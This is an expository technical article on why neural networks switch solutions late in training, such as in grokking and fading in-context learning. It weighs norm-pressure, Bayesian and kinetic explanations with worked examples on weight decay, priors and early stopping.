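# Telling apart norm-pressure, Bayesian and kinetic explanations of late solution switches in neural networks

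## Late solution switches and three ways to explain them

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an optimizer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs as a single number, the training loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps the loss flattens, but the network may still change how it solves its task. In a late solution switch, one learned strategy replaces another in determining the network's outputs, long after the first good solution formed. The loss curve may show almost no sign of the switch.

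Late solution switches have three competing explanations. On the norm-pressure explanation, the network switches because training penalizes large weights and the later solution works with smaller ones. On the Bayesian explanation, training resembles statistical inference, in which simple solutions start with an advantage that growing evidence overcomes. On the kinetic explanation, the later solution simply takes longer to learn. Despite their differences, these explanations often predict the same curves.

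### Two switches in opposite directions

The best-known late switch is grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training set. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small networks trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. The paper's most famous curve comes from division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), with half the table as training data. The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly in under 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any ability on the other half for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near step one million.

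Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a related task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of modern language models) on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network memorized those pairs early, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found from the weights that the network's late strategy is to place each number at an angle on a circle and add numbers by composing rotations.

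Nanda and colleagues also tracked this strategy's strength during training and found that it grew gradually, well before test accuracy rose. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation (a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation) and cleanup, when the memorizing parts shrink away and test accuracy jumps. The later strategy can therefore be present in the network for a long time before it determines the outputs. This is why the switch time T, the training time at which the later strategy overtakes the earlier one, needs a stated criterion. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%.

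Fading in-context learning is a switch in the opposite direction, from in-context to in-weights learning. In-context learning means solving a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, while in-weights learning relies on associations stored in the weights during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that either kind of learning could solve. Each input contained eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters, then a ninth picture whose label the network had to supply. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so copying the matching character's label always worked. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize all 1,600 labels.

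To find out which strategy the network was using, Singh and colleagues tested it on inputs where only one strategy could succeed. In one test they relabelled the characters at random, so memorized labels were useless. In another they removed the matching characters from the input, so there was nothing to copy. In-context learning emerged, peaked and faded, while in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The researchers ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments in the same setting had stopped after 500,000, before the peak, and so missed the decline.

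A transient solution is a strategy that appears during training and later fades while the training loss keeps falling. Singh and colleagues call this effect, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

At least in small networks, the end state is odder than plain memorization, because the network uses memorized associations only to choose among the labels in its input. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, reproduced the fade in a two-layer transformer that saw only two labelled pictures before the query. When the correct label appeared in the input but was attached to the wrong picture, the trained network still picked it over the alternative 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was absent, the network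 had almost no ability to classify the query.

In a related family of experiments, both strategies have exact formulas. The network sees a few input-output pairs that follow a hidden rule, such as a noisy linear relation, and predicts the next output. The rules used in training come from a fixed list, whose length is called the task diversity. The generalizing predictor is ideal for the whole family of rules, and the memorizing predictor is ideal for only the rules on the list. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on lists of many lengths. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved toward the memorizing one. With 362 or more, they went to the generalizing predictor and stayed there for the rest of the run.

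### Norms, penalties and posteriors

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, a measure of how large the weights are overall. Weight decay, of strength λ, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In its simplest form the update is

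w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·(gradient of the loss).

Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1, so weight decay shrank every weight by a thousandth at each step. (Their optimizer rescales the gradient term but not the decay term.) At that rate, a weight that the gradient no longer maintains would halve in about 700 steps.

The loss keeps weight decay from shrinking the weights to zero. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the usual loss keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the others grows. With two possible answers, a lead of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007 and a lead of 10 gives about 0.00005, though both count as correct. So the training loss can keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%. The effective logit scale is the typical size of the scores that the loss function receives. Larger weights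 usually mean a larger scale, so the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior assigns a probability to each candidate solution before any data arrive, and the posterior is the updated probability afterwards. The posterior log-odds of two solutions is the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Each piece of evidence adds a term to it.

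Suppose the prior makes a simple solution 1,000 times as probable as a complex one, and each data point is 1% more probable under the complex one. The two solutions become equally probable after 694 data points. The complex solution has very little of the posterior for the first few hundred points, but its share later climbs from 10% to 90% within about 440 points. A small, steady advantage can therefore produce a late and fairly quick switch without any change in the underlying process.

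### The three explanations

The norm-pressure explanation starts from the weight penalty. In an early version, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm and typically found an L shape for the training loss and a U shape for the test loss, which means that a network can fit its training data at norms where it generalizes badly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to circuits within the network. If a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both answer the training questions, the more efficient one, meaning the one that produces larger scores for a given weight norm, ends up stronger because it lowers the loss with less penalty. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it needs more weight norm to produce the same scores as the dataset grows, while a generalizing circuit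 doesn't. Varma and colleagues confirmed both points. They also predicted, and then observed, that a network which has grokked returns to memorizing if training continues on a small enough subset of the data.

Two findings are hard to reconcile with the norm-pressure explanation. First, Power and colleagues produced their million-step curve without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete for such cases, though they suspect that gradient descent has some similar bias of its own. Second, Singh and colleagues interpreted their 2023 results on fading in-context learning in terms of norms, but a weight penalty preserved in-context learning in their networks, so norm pressure works against the switch there. As of mid-2026, the dispute was still open even for grokking. Truong and colleagues describe a literature split between reports of a critical weight norm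 and arguments that the norm merely accompanies the change.

On the Bayesian explanation, the switch happens as it does in the worked example above. Carroll and colleagues borrow a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. After n data points, the log-odds of the later solution over the earlier one are roughly

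n·(how much lower its loss is) − log n·(how much higher its complexity is).

Complexity here means the local learning coefficient C, an effective parameter count for a solution. It is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. Since n grows faster than log n, the trade-off eventually favors a more accurate solution, however complex it is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar trade-off with a different measure of complexity, and fits it to trained networks using three free parameters. Nobody who defends the Bayesian explanation thinks that gradient descent literally performs Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues propose a resemblance, governed by principles that nobody has yet worked out. They also concede that this trade-off does not cover grokking, where the network moves to a simpler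 solution of about equal loss. Explaining grokking requires smaller terms that the formula leaves out. The Bayesian explanation is therefore best suited to fading in-context learning, and norm pressure to grokking.

The kinetic explanation needs neither a penalty nor a prior to account for a delay. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, treat the network as two nearly independent parts whose scores are added together. One copies labels from the input and the other memorizes them. Each part learns at its own pace and slows down when the other has already removed most of the loss. The copying part can therefore dominate early while memorization continues slowly. Their model does need a weight penalty for the copying part to fade afterwards, so the account is a hybrid. Singh and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, also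 describe a race, but between strategies that share parts of the network. The second layer of their network did much the same job before and after the switch, while the first layer changed its role. In-context learning appeared first because it was fast to learn and lay close to the path towards the slower strategy.

### What it means for two explanations to be equivalent

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they make the same predictions for everything measured so far. A new kind of measurement can end the equivalence, but how hard that is depends on why their predictions match.

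Two explanations are sometimes exactly equivalent, meaning that they contain the same formula under different names. The standard example is a penalty on squared weights, which is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The weights that minimize the penalized loss are therefore also the most probable weights given that prior and the data, so measuring them cannot favour one description over the other. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as how the weights change during training or how the posterior spreads around its peak.

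Equivalence within a fit is weaker. The formulas differ, but each has free parameters that can be adjusted so that both fit the same data. Suppose a curve fitted to the later strategy's share of the outputs shows that the strategy starts with a large handicap. A Bayesian would call the handicap a complexity penalty and someone with a kinetic view would call it a slow start, but both would report the same number and the same excellent fit. To separate the two explanations, one has to measure the disputed quantity independently or test whether the fitted value still works, unchanged, in a new experiment.

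Most of the agreement between the three explanations is even looser. They are equivalent only in signature, meaning that they predict curves of the same general shape but would give different values if anyone worked them out. The table lists five such signatures. For norm pressure, it assumes a switch towards the solution with the smaller norm, as in grokking.

| Signature | Norm pressure | Bayesian | Kinetic |
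|---|---|---|---|
| A simple or fast solution comes first | The costlier circuit happens to form quickly | The prior favours the simpler solution | The faster learner arrives first |
| Long delay | The efficient circuit builds up slowly while old weights shrink | Evidence has to outgrow the prior | The slow strategy gets little push once the loss is low |
| S-shaped takeover | Norm shifts between circuits, and the stronger one decides the output | A share of the posterior is an S-shaped function of the log-odds | The slow strategy overtakes, then levels off |
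| Training loss falls throughout | Larger scores for the same norm | The later solution fits the data better | Each strategy grows by lowering the loss |
| Later switch when the second solution is harder | Smaller saving in norm, so a weaker pull | Larger complexity gap, so more evidence needed | Slower growth |

A solution's simplicity is easy to confuse with how fast a network learns it, because the usual sign that a solution is simple for a network is that the network finds it early. Unless researchers measure complexity separately from speed, the order in which solutions appear fits either explanation. Grokking is a partial exception, because the memorizing solution appears first and is by most accounts more complex than the generalizing solution that follows. This counts against the leading-order Bayesian formula, but not against a version that includes the smaller terms.

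The delay is the most striking feature of these curves but probably the least informative, because even a thousandfold delay is compatible with too many mechanisms to identify one. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in Bayesian neural networks, but also in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or circuits. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model where both complexity and error guide the search for a solution.

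A share that begins near zero and ends near one has to flatten at both ends, so some kind of S-shaped curve is close to guaranteed. The choice of measurement can make the S sharper. In the networks of Nanda and colleagues, the rotation strategy strengthened smoothly, but test accuracy jumped, since it measures only whether the top-scoring answer is right. The exact form of the S could still be informative, because Wurgaft and colleagues predict a specific one.

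A falling loss says even less, because lowering the loss is what the optimizer does, whatever the reason for the switch.

There is plenty of evidence on the effect of difficulty, and all of it shows later switches on harder tasks. Power and colleagues, working with permutations of five objects, found that near the smallest workable training sets, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the switch time grows faster than in proportion to task diversity. But a task with more to memorize is both more complex to represent and slower to learn, so the direction of the effect was expected and does not separate the explanations. Its steepness might, if researchers derived a numerical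 prediction from each explanation in advance. Varma and colleagues list the steep rise in grokking time on small datasets among the puzzles that their theory leaves unsolved.

### Which solution wins, and when

Part of the disagreement arises because the explanations do not all answer the same question. One question is why a network ends up with one solution rather than another. Another is why it switches at step 10,000 rather than at step 500.

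Varma and colleagues built a small simulation of a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, each with one adjustable strength. When the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When they made it less efficient, it never took over. When they kept it efficient but let both circuits learn equally fast, test loss fell without a delay. Efficiency therefore determined which circuit won, and the difference in learning speed caused the delay. This means their norm-pressure account includes a kinetic component, and they say they don't know why generalizing circuits develop more slowly.

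The 2025 model of Singh and colleagues has the same two adjustable factors. One term in its loss sets how much better the slow strategy is in the end, and the sizes of the strategies' components set how fast each one is learned. When they removed the final advantage and kept the speeds the same, the model learned the fast strategy first and kept it. They then ran an equivalent test in real transformers. Normally the network has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, which puts in-context learning at a slight disadvantage. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded.

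Norm pressure can explain which solution a network ends up with, while kinetics explains when the same network switches to it. If altering the weight penalty changes which solution the network ends up with, that does not refute a kinetic account of the switch time. Nor does an experiment that moves the switch time show what determines the solution.

The Bayesian explanation is more ambitious because it uses one formula to predict both which solution wins in the long run, from the loss gap, and when the switch happens, from the point where the log-odds cross zero. This also makes it easier to refute. By the formula, Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more tasks should eventually have switched from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one, which always has a slightly lower loss, but they never did. Carroll and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including limited capacity,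 too little training and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but leave the question open.

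## Check whether a norm penalty and a Gaussian prior make the same prediction

The proof that a penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior is short, but it applies only to a single point in weight space, at one dataset size, and with an optimizer that actually minimizes the penalized loss. Most grokking experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### From a penalty to a prior

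Take a training set of n examples. The usual classification loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Write L(w) for the average of this loss over the training set, and ‖w‖ for the weight norm. Training with an L2 penalty (the standard name for a penalty on the squared norm) means minimizing

L(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖².

Multiplying everything by n leaves the minimum where it was:

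n·L(w) + (nλ/2)·‖w‖².

The first term is now the negative logarithm of the probability of all n correct answers. Next, take a prior under which the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance s². Its negative logarithm is ‖w‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities, so the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

n·L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²).

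The two expressions are identical when s² = 1/(nλ). The weights with the lowest penalized loss are then the posterior mode, the point where the posterior density is highest.

Textbook derivations, such as the one in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), start from the full negative log-likelihood, so the number of training examples, n, never appears. Training code usually averages the loss, which makes the penalty that matches a given prior depend on n. In regression, the matching penalty also depends on the noise in the data. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) finds that when the squared errors are summed, the penalty coefficient equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The same coefficient can therefore correspond to a tight prior with clean data or a loose prior with noisy data.

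If λ stays at 0.01, the implied prior variance with 10,000 examples is 1/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.01, so a typical weight is about 0.1 in size. With 100,000 examples, the variance is 0.001 and a typical weight is about 0.03. A fixed λ is therefore a prior that tightens as the data grow. Someone who chose a prior before seeing any data would keep the variance s² fixed, and so would cut λ tenfold whenever the dataset grew tenfold. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) points out that a fixed prior's contribution to the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it becomes negligible with enough data. In Bayesian terms, an experiment that varies the amount of data at constant λ changes both the evidence and the prior.

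In practice, the best λ does seem to fall roughly as 1/n, at least for AdamW, the optimizer in many grokking experiments. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet and a small language model on parts of a web-text collection. The best λ fell as the datasets grew, as a fixed Gaussian prior would require, but they explain the drop without a prior. Under AdamW, the current weights are a moving average of recent updates, reaching back about 1/(ηλ) steps. The best span for this average, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed with dataset size. A larger dataset takes more steps per pass, so covering the same number of passes requires a smaller λ. Changing the number of examples per step while keeping n fixed could separate the two explanations. The best λ should change if the moving-average explanation is right,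 whereas a fixed prior gives no reason for it to change.

### The most probable weights and the most probable solution

The posterior mode is a single point, whereas a solution such as "memorize the table" corresponds to a region of weight settings that all implement it. The posterior probability of a solution is the density added up over its region, so it depends on the region's volume as well as its peak density. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these volumes can differ by enormous factors.

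The local learning coefficient C measures this. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the volume of weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum, which shrinks roughly as ε to the power C. If ε becomes ten times smaller, a solution keeps about one part in 10²⁵ of its volume when C = 25 and one part in 10³⁰ when C = 30. In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter affects the predictions, C is half the number of parameters. In the log-odds formula from singular learning theory, a solution's complexity penalty is C·log n.

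Norm and volume can favour different solutions. Suppose that A and B fit 10,000 examples equally well, under a prior with variance 1. A has a squared norm of 100 and C = 30, and B has a squared norm of 120 and C = 25. The log prior density is higher at A by (120 − 100)/2 = 10 nats (units of natural log-odds), a factor of about 22,000. But each unit of C lowers a solution's log posterior probability by log 10,000, or about 9.21 nats, so A's five extra units lower it by 46 nats. The posterior therefore favours B by 36 nats, or more than 10¹⁵ to one. By the identity above, this prior corresponds to λ = 0.0001. An optimizer that found the lowest penalized loss would choose A, while a random draw from the posterior would almost certainly come from B.

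The example depends heavily on the assumption of equal loss. If B's average loss were just 0.0036 higher, its lead would vanish. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, which may differ between the two solutions.

Dataset size can also reverse the result. Under a fixed prior, A's advantage stays at 10 nats while B's grows with log n. If λ is instead fixed at 0.0001, A's advantage is n/1,000 nats and exceeds B's above about 54,500 examples, so norm and volume together then favour A. This threshold is rough because a penalty that grows in proportion to the dataset acts like part of the loss and would change C itself.

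There is some evidence that counting weight settings predicts what trained networks do. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous item in a sequence. Starting from Gaussian priors on the weights, they averaged the weights out to get a posterior over attention patterns, which describe how much each position in the sequence draws on every other. This posterior accounts for how many weight settings produce each pattern. At around 300 training sequences, the most probable pattern jumped from one that spreads attention widely to one that copies. They saw the transition both when they sampled from the posterior and when they trained with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. However, this transition happens as the amount of data grows, whereas a late switch happens as training continues on the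 same data.

In grokking, training can take a long time to reach the solutions that occupy more volume in weight space. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) treats weight settings as the states of a physical system and measures volume as entropy. Generalizing solutions had higher entropy than memorizing ones, and no large-scale barrier stood in the way, yet AdamW stayed among the memorizing solutions for a long time. So a posterior can rank the two solutions correctly without predicting when a network will switch.

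### The same function at different norms

Sets of weights that compute the same function can have different norms. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01. A penalty pulls the network back to the balanced version, so comparing two solutions by norm makes sense only once each has reached its own minimum norm. Cullen and colleagues emphasize that C does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the network, so it avoids this problem.

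In some networks, solutions cannot be ranked by their norm. If normalization makes the outputs independent of the overall scale of the weights, a penalty can shrink the weights towards zero without changing what the network computes. For example, by a result Wang and Aitchison proved for AdamW, a run with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 gives the same outputs at every step as a run with η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and starting weights ten times as large (plus a matching change to a small constant in the optimizer). The second network's squared norm is 100 times the first's. The norm can still affect how training unfolds. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) found that holding the norm higher delays grokking in networks whose outputs do depend on the scale of the weights.

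The shape of the penalty also depends on the coordinates. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a classifier with one reliable but faint feature, of strength ε, and hundreds of features that are pure noise. The network's reliance on the reliable feature is θ = ε·u·v, where u and v are two separate weights. For a given θ, the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is smallest when u and v are equal in size, where it equals (λ/ε)·|θ|. The squared penalty on the weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on θ, which can hold θ at exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty on θ would only shrink it. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the paper's theory predicts that θ is zero once λ reaches 0.001.

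A Gaussian prior on a network's weights is quite different from a Gaussian prior on what the network does. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) proves that Gaussian weights give Gaussian unit values only in the first layer. For ReLU-like units in layer ℓ, the probability of a value larger than x falls off roughly as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), so extreme values become more likely with depth.

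### Weight decay in AdamW

The identity also requires that training minimize the penalized loss, which AdamW does not do. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to prevent this. AdamW rescales only the gradient of the unpenalized loss and shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

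"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" proves that an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are the same under plain gradient descent, given the right coefficient. For an optimizer that rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. For example, suppose the loss gradient stays at 0.001 on one weight and 0.1 on another, with λ = 1. Under plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty, the weights settle at sizes of 0.001 and 0.1. AdamW divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights settle at a size of 1.

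If the rescaling factors never changed, AdamW would still minimize a penalized loss, but with a separate penalty for each weight. In Bayesian terms, each weight would have its own prior variance, smaller where gradients are typically larger. But Adam keeps re-estimating those factors from the data, so the variances depend on the data and the stage of training and don't define a prior in the usual sense.

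Decoupled weight decay does fit a different Bayesian interpretation, a theory by Laurence Aitchison that Loshchilov and Hutter describe. In this theory, the optimizer tracks the best value of each weight while the other weights change. Decoupled decay corresponds to a prior under which that best value drifts towards zero by a fixed fraction at every step. The strength of this prior accumulates over steps, so the formula s² = 1/(nλ) no longer applies. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that the best weight decay falls as the number of updates rises. A fixed prior on the weights cannot explain this, because extra updates add no data.

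### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

The circuit-efficiency account is the most developed norm-pressure explanation. Varma and colleagues derived it for an L2 penalty but tested it with AdamW, using η = 0.001 and, in most runs, λ = 1. Strictly speaking, their experiments therefore do not test a prediction about a posterior mode.

Varma and colleagues compare the efficiency of two circuits by scaling both until they produce the same average scores and then comparing their norms. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) summarizes efficiency as the ratio of scores to norm, but they avoid that definition because the ratio changes as a circuit's weights are scaled up. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by 2^κ.

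Efficiency concerns the norm per unit of output, which is also different from the network's total norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Golechha that grokking occurs outside the norm range *Omnigrok* singled out, and concludes that the norm alone cannot explain grokking. This is a problem for theories based on a critical total norm, but much less so for a theory based on efficiency.

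Varma and colleagues prove how a norm penalty distributes strength among circuits that give the same answers on the training data. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. If κ is below 2, every circuit remains, with strength proportional to its norm raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The memorizing circuit needed twice the norm of the generalizing one, so the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong.

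With fewer than five examples, say, memorizing should incur a smaller norm penalty than generalizing. The penalty for memorizing rises with every example, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. This size should be the same at every penalty strength λ, because λ scales both circuits' penalties equally and so cancels from the comparison.

Varma and colleagues trained networks with only one kind of circuit so that they could measure each kind's efficiency separately. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorize, and others on large datasets, so that these would generalize. They kept only the generalizing networks in which the rotation method accounted for more than 95% of the strength of the scores. The trends matched the theory, but results varied widely between random seeds, and some memorizing networks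 were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test whether taking data away reverses grokking, Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. They tried seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on small enough subsets the network stopped generalizing, which they call ungrokking. Final test accuracy rose sharply with subset size, from almost zero to high values, and changing λ made practically no difference. They also saw clear ungrokking across nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations, mostly at a threshold that did not depend on λ. Ungrokking differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which networks forget because they are learning new material, since the subsets contained nothing new.

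Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might generalize late but only partially. To look for this semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before improving. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would generalize fully with more training, in which case semi-grokking would be a slow stage rather than a balance between two circuits.

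Uneven coverage of the table could also be a simpler cause of partial generalization. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that test accuracy depends on which parts of the table the training set covers, and that removing strips or squares from the training set can cap the accuracy that grokking reaches. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) likewise treats the critical dataset size as corresponding to a coverage threshold. Varma and colleagues chose their examples at random, so large gaps are unlikely, but with only 12% of the table in the training set, chance differences in coverage may still matter.

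### The same results in Bayesian terms

With a true L2 penalty, circuit efficiency would already be a Bayesian theory about the posterior mode. If the memorizing and generalizing circuits need norms M and G to produce the same outputs, the generalizing circuit's log prior density is higher by nλ(M² − G²)/2 nats. To differ from circuit efficiency, a Bayesian explanation has to include the volume of parameter space that each solution occupies.

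*How to explain grokking* (2024) derives a critical dataset size without referring to the norm. In its account, the network wanders at random among weight settings that fit the training data. The true solution lies in a wide valley of the loss landscape, and the memorizing ones lie in narrow ravines. Each new example rules out some memorizing settings, and the logarithm of their volume falls linearly as the dataset grows. The threshold can be sharp. If each example lowers the memorizing solution's log posterior weight by 0.1 nats more than the generalizing solution's, the generalizing solution's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% within 92 examples. Removing examples restores the memorizing solution's volume, so the account also predicts ungrokking. It further predicts that grokking time rises exponentially as the dataset shrinks, though Varma and colleagues describe the actual rise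 as faster than exponential.

The lack of any effect from λ is more informative. As described above, λ cancels if norm alone decides the outcome, and it should hardly matter if volume alone does. If both count, the posterior's threshold should move with λ. In the example of A and B, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 turns A's 10 nats into 1,000 and reverses the outcome. The overlapping ungrokking curves are therefore evidence against a posterior in which norm and volume favor opposite solutions with similar strength. They don't show which of the two dominates, and the comparison is loose because Varma and colleagues varied AdamW's weight decay, not the variance of a prior.

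Both the Bayesian and norm-penalty explanations have trouble accounting for semi-grokking. If memorizing and generalizing networks formed two separate regions with equal posterior probability, half of all runs should end in each and few in between. A Bayesian explanation would need a third region, made up of mixed networks, with enough volume of its own. The efficiency theorem has the same difficulty when κ is 2 or more, as it is for any ReLU network with at least two layers. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it.

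Measuring C as well as the norm in the memorization-only and generalization-only networks would allow a more direct comparison. Cullen and colleagues have taken a step towards this by deriving exact formulas for C in small two-layer networks that learn modular addition. Under their assumptions, C depends on the number of active hidden units and not on the size of the weights. For addition modulo 113, each active unit would add 169 to C. In training, their estimates of C tracked the onset of generalization. They use C only to identify which solution the posterior favours, and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimizer.

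Neither norm nor volume can explain why the starting point matters, because the lowest penalized loss and the posterior both depend on the data and the penalty but not on where training began. A network that started from a generalizing solution still reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. For this reason, Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. On small datasets, the networks with a generalizing start also ended with a lower training loss, so random starts had led to worse solutions.

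The learning rate can also determine which solution a network reaches. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports experiments on addition modulo 127 with 3,225 training examples, close to the boundary between generalizing and memorizing. Training with Adam led to a generalizing solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a memorizing one at 0.005. The memorizing solution was better by the paper's measure of solution quality, so the lower learning rates had kept the network near a generalizing solution that was only locally best.

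A threshold can even come from speed alone. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song (2026) measured how long small transformers take to generalize on modular arithmetic and how long they take to memorize random labels of comparable complexity. The model size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which consistent grokking begins. Song extrapolated the trends to predict that models would not grok consistently at any size on some datasets, and experiments with larger primes supported this.

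## Check whether slow growth could pass for a complexity penalty

Differences in learning speed can look like a preference for simplicity even when nothing penalizes complexity. The resemblance can be worked out exactly in two cases. Stopping linear regression early has much the same effect as penalizing squared weights, and competition between exponentially growing strategies follows the same formula as Bayes' rule.

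### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength λ. Early stopping runs gradient descent without a penalty, starting with all weights at zero and stopping before it converges. The two are easiest to compare using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

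Gradient flow and ridge regression each recover a fraction of the unpenalized best fit along every direction in weight space. The fraction depends on the direction's curvature s, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit. (In the previous section s² was a prior variance; here s is always a curvature.) Curvature is high in directions where the inputs vary a lot. By time t, gradient flow has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−st), while ridge regression recovers s/(s + λ). The two fractions are similar when λ = 1/t. The table compares them at t = 10.

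| Curvature s | Early stopping recovers | Ridge with λ = 0.1 recovers | Penalty that would match early stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Both methods leave the direction with the lowest curvature almost unlearned. Someone who saw only the final weights of the early-stopped run might conclude that training had penalized that direction, when the run had just stopped before learning it. Without any penalty, gradient flow learns 99% of a direction with curvature 1 by t = 4.6, but takes until t = 4,605 if the curvature is 0.001.

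*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, at every t and for any inputs, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. Risk here means the expected squared error of the estimated weights. The proof compares the methods one direction at a time. Early stopping never misses more of the true signal than ridge does, because exp(−x) is never larger than 1/(1 + x). It does pick up more noise, because it recovers a larger fraction of both signal and noise. That fraction is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, and squaring this gives 1.69. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio of risks never exceeded 1.22. With the methods matched by weight norm instead of by λ = 1/t, it never exceeded 1.005.

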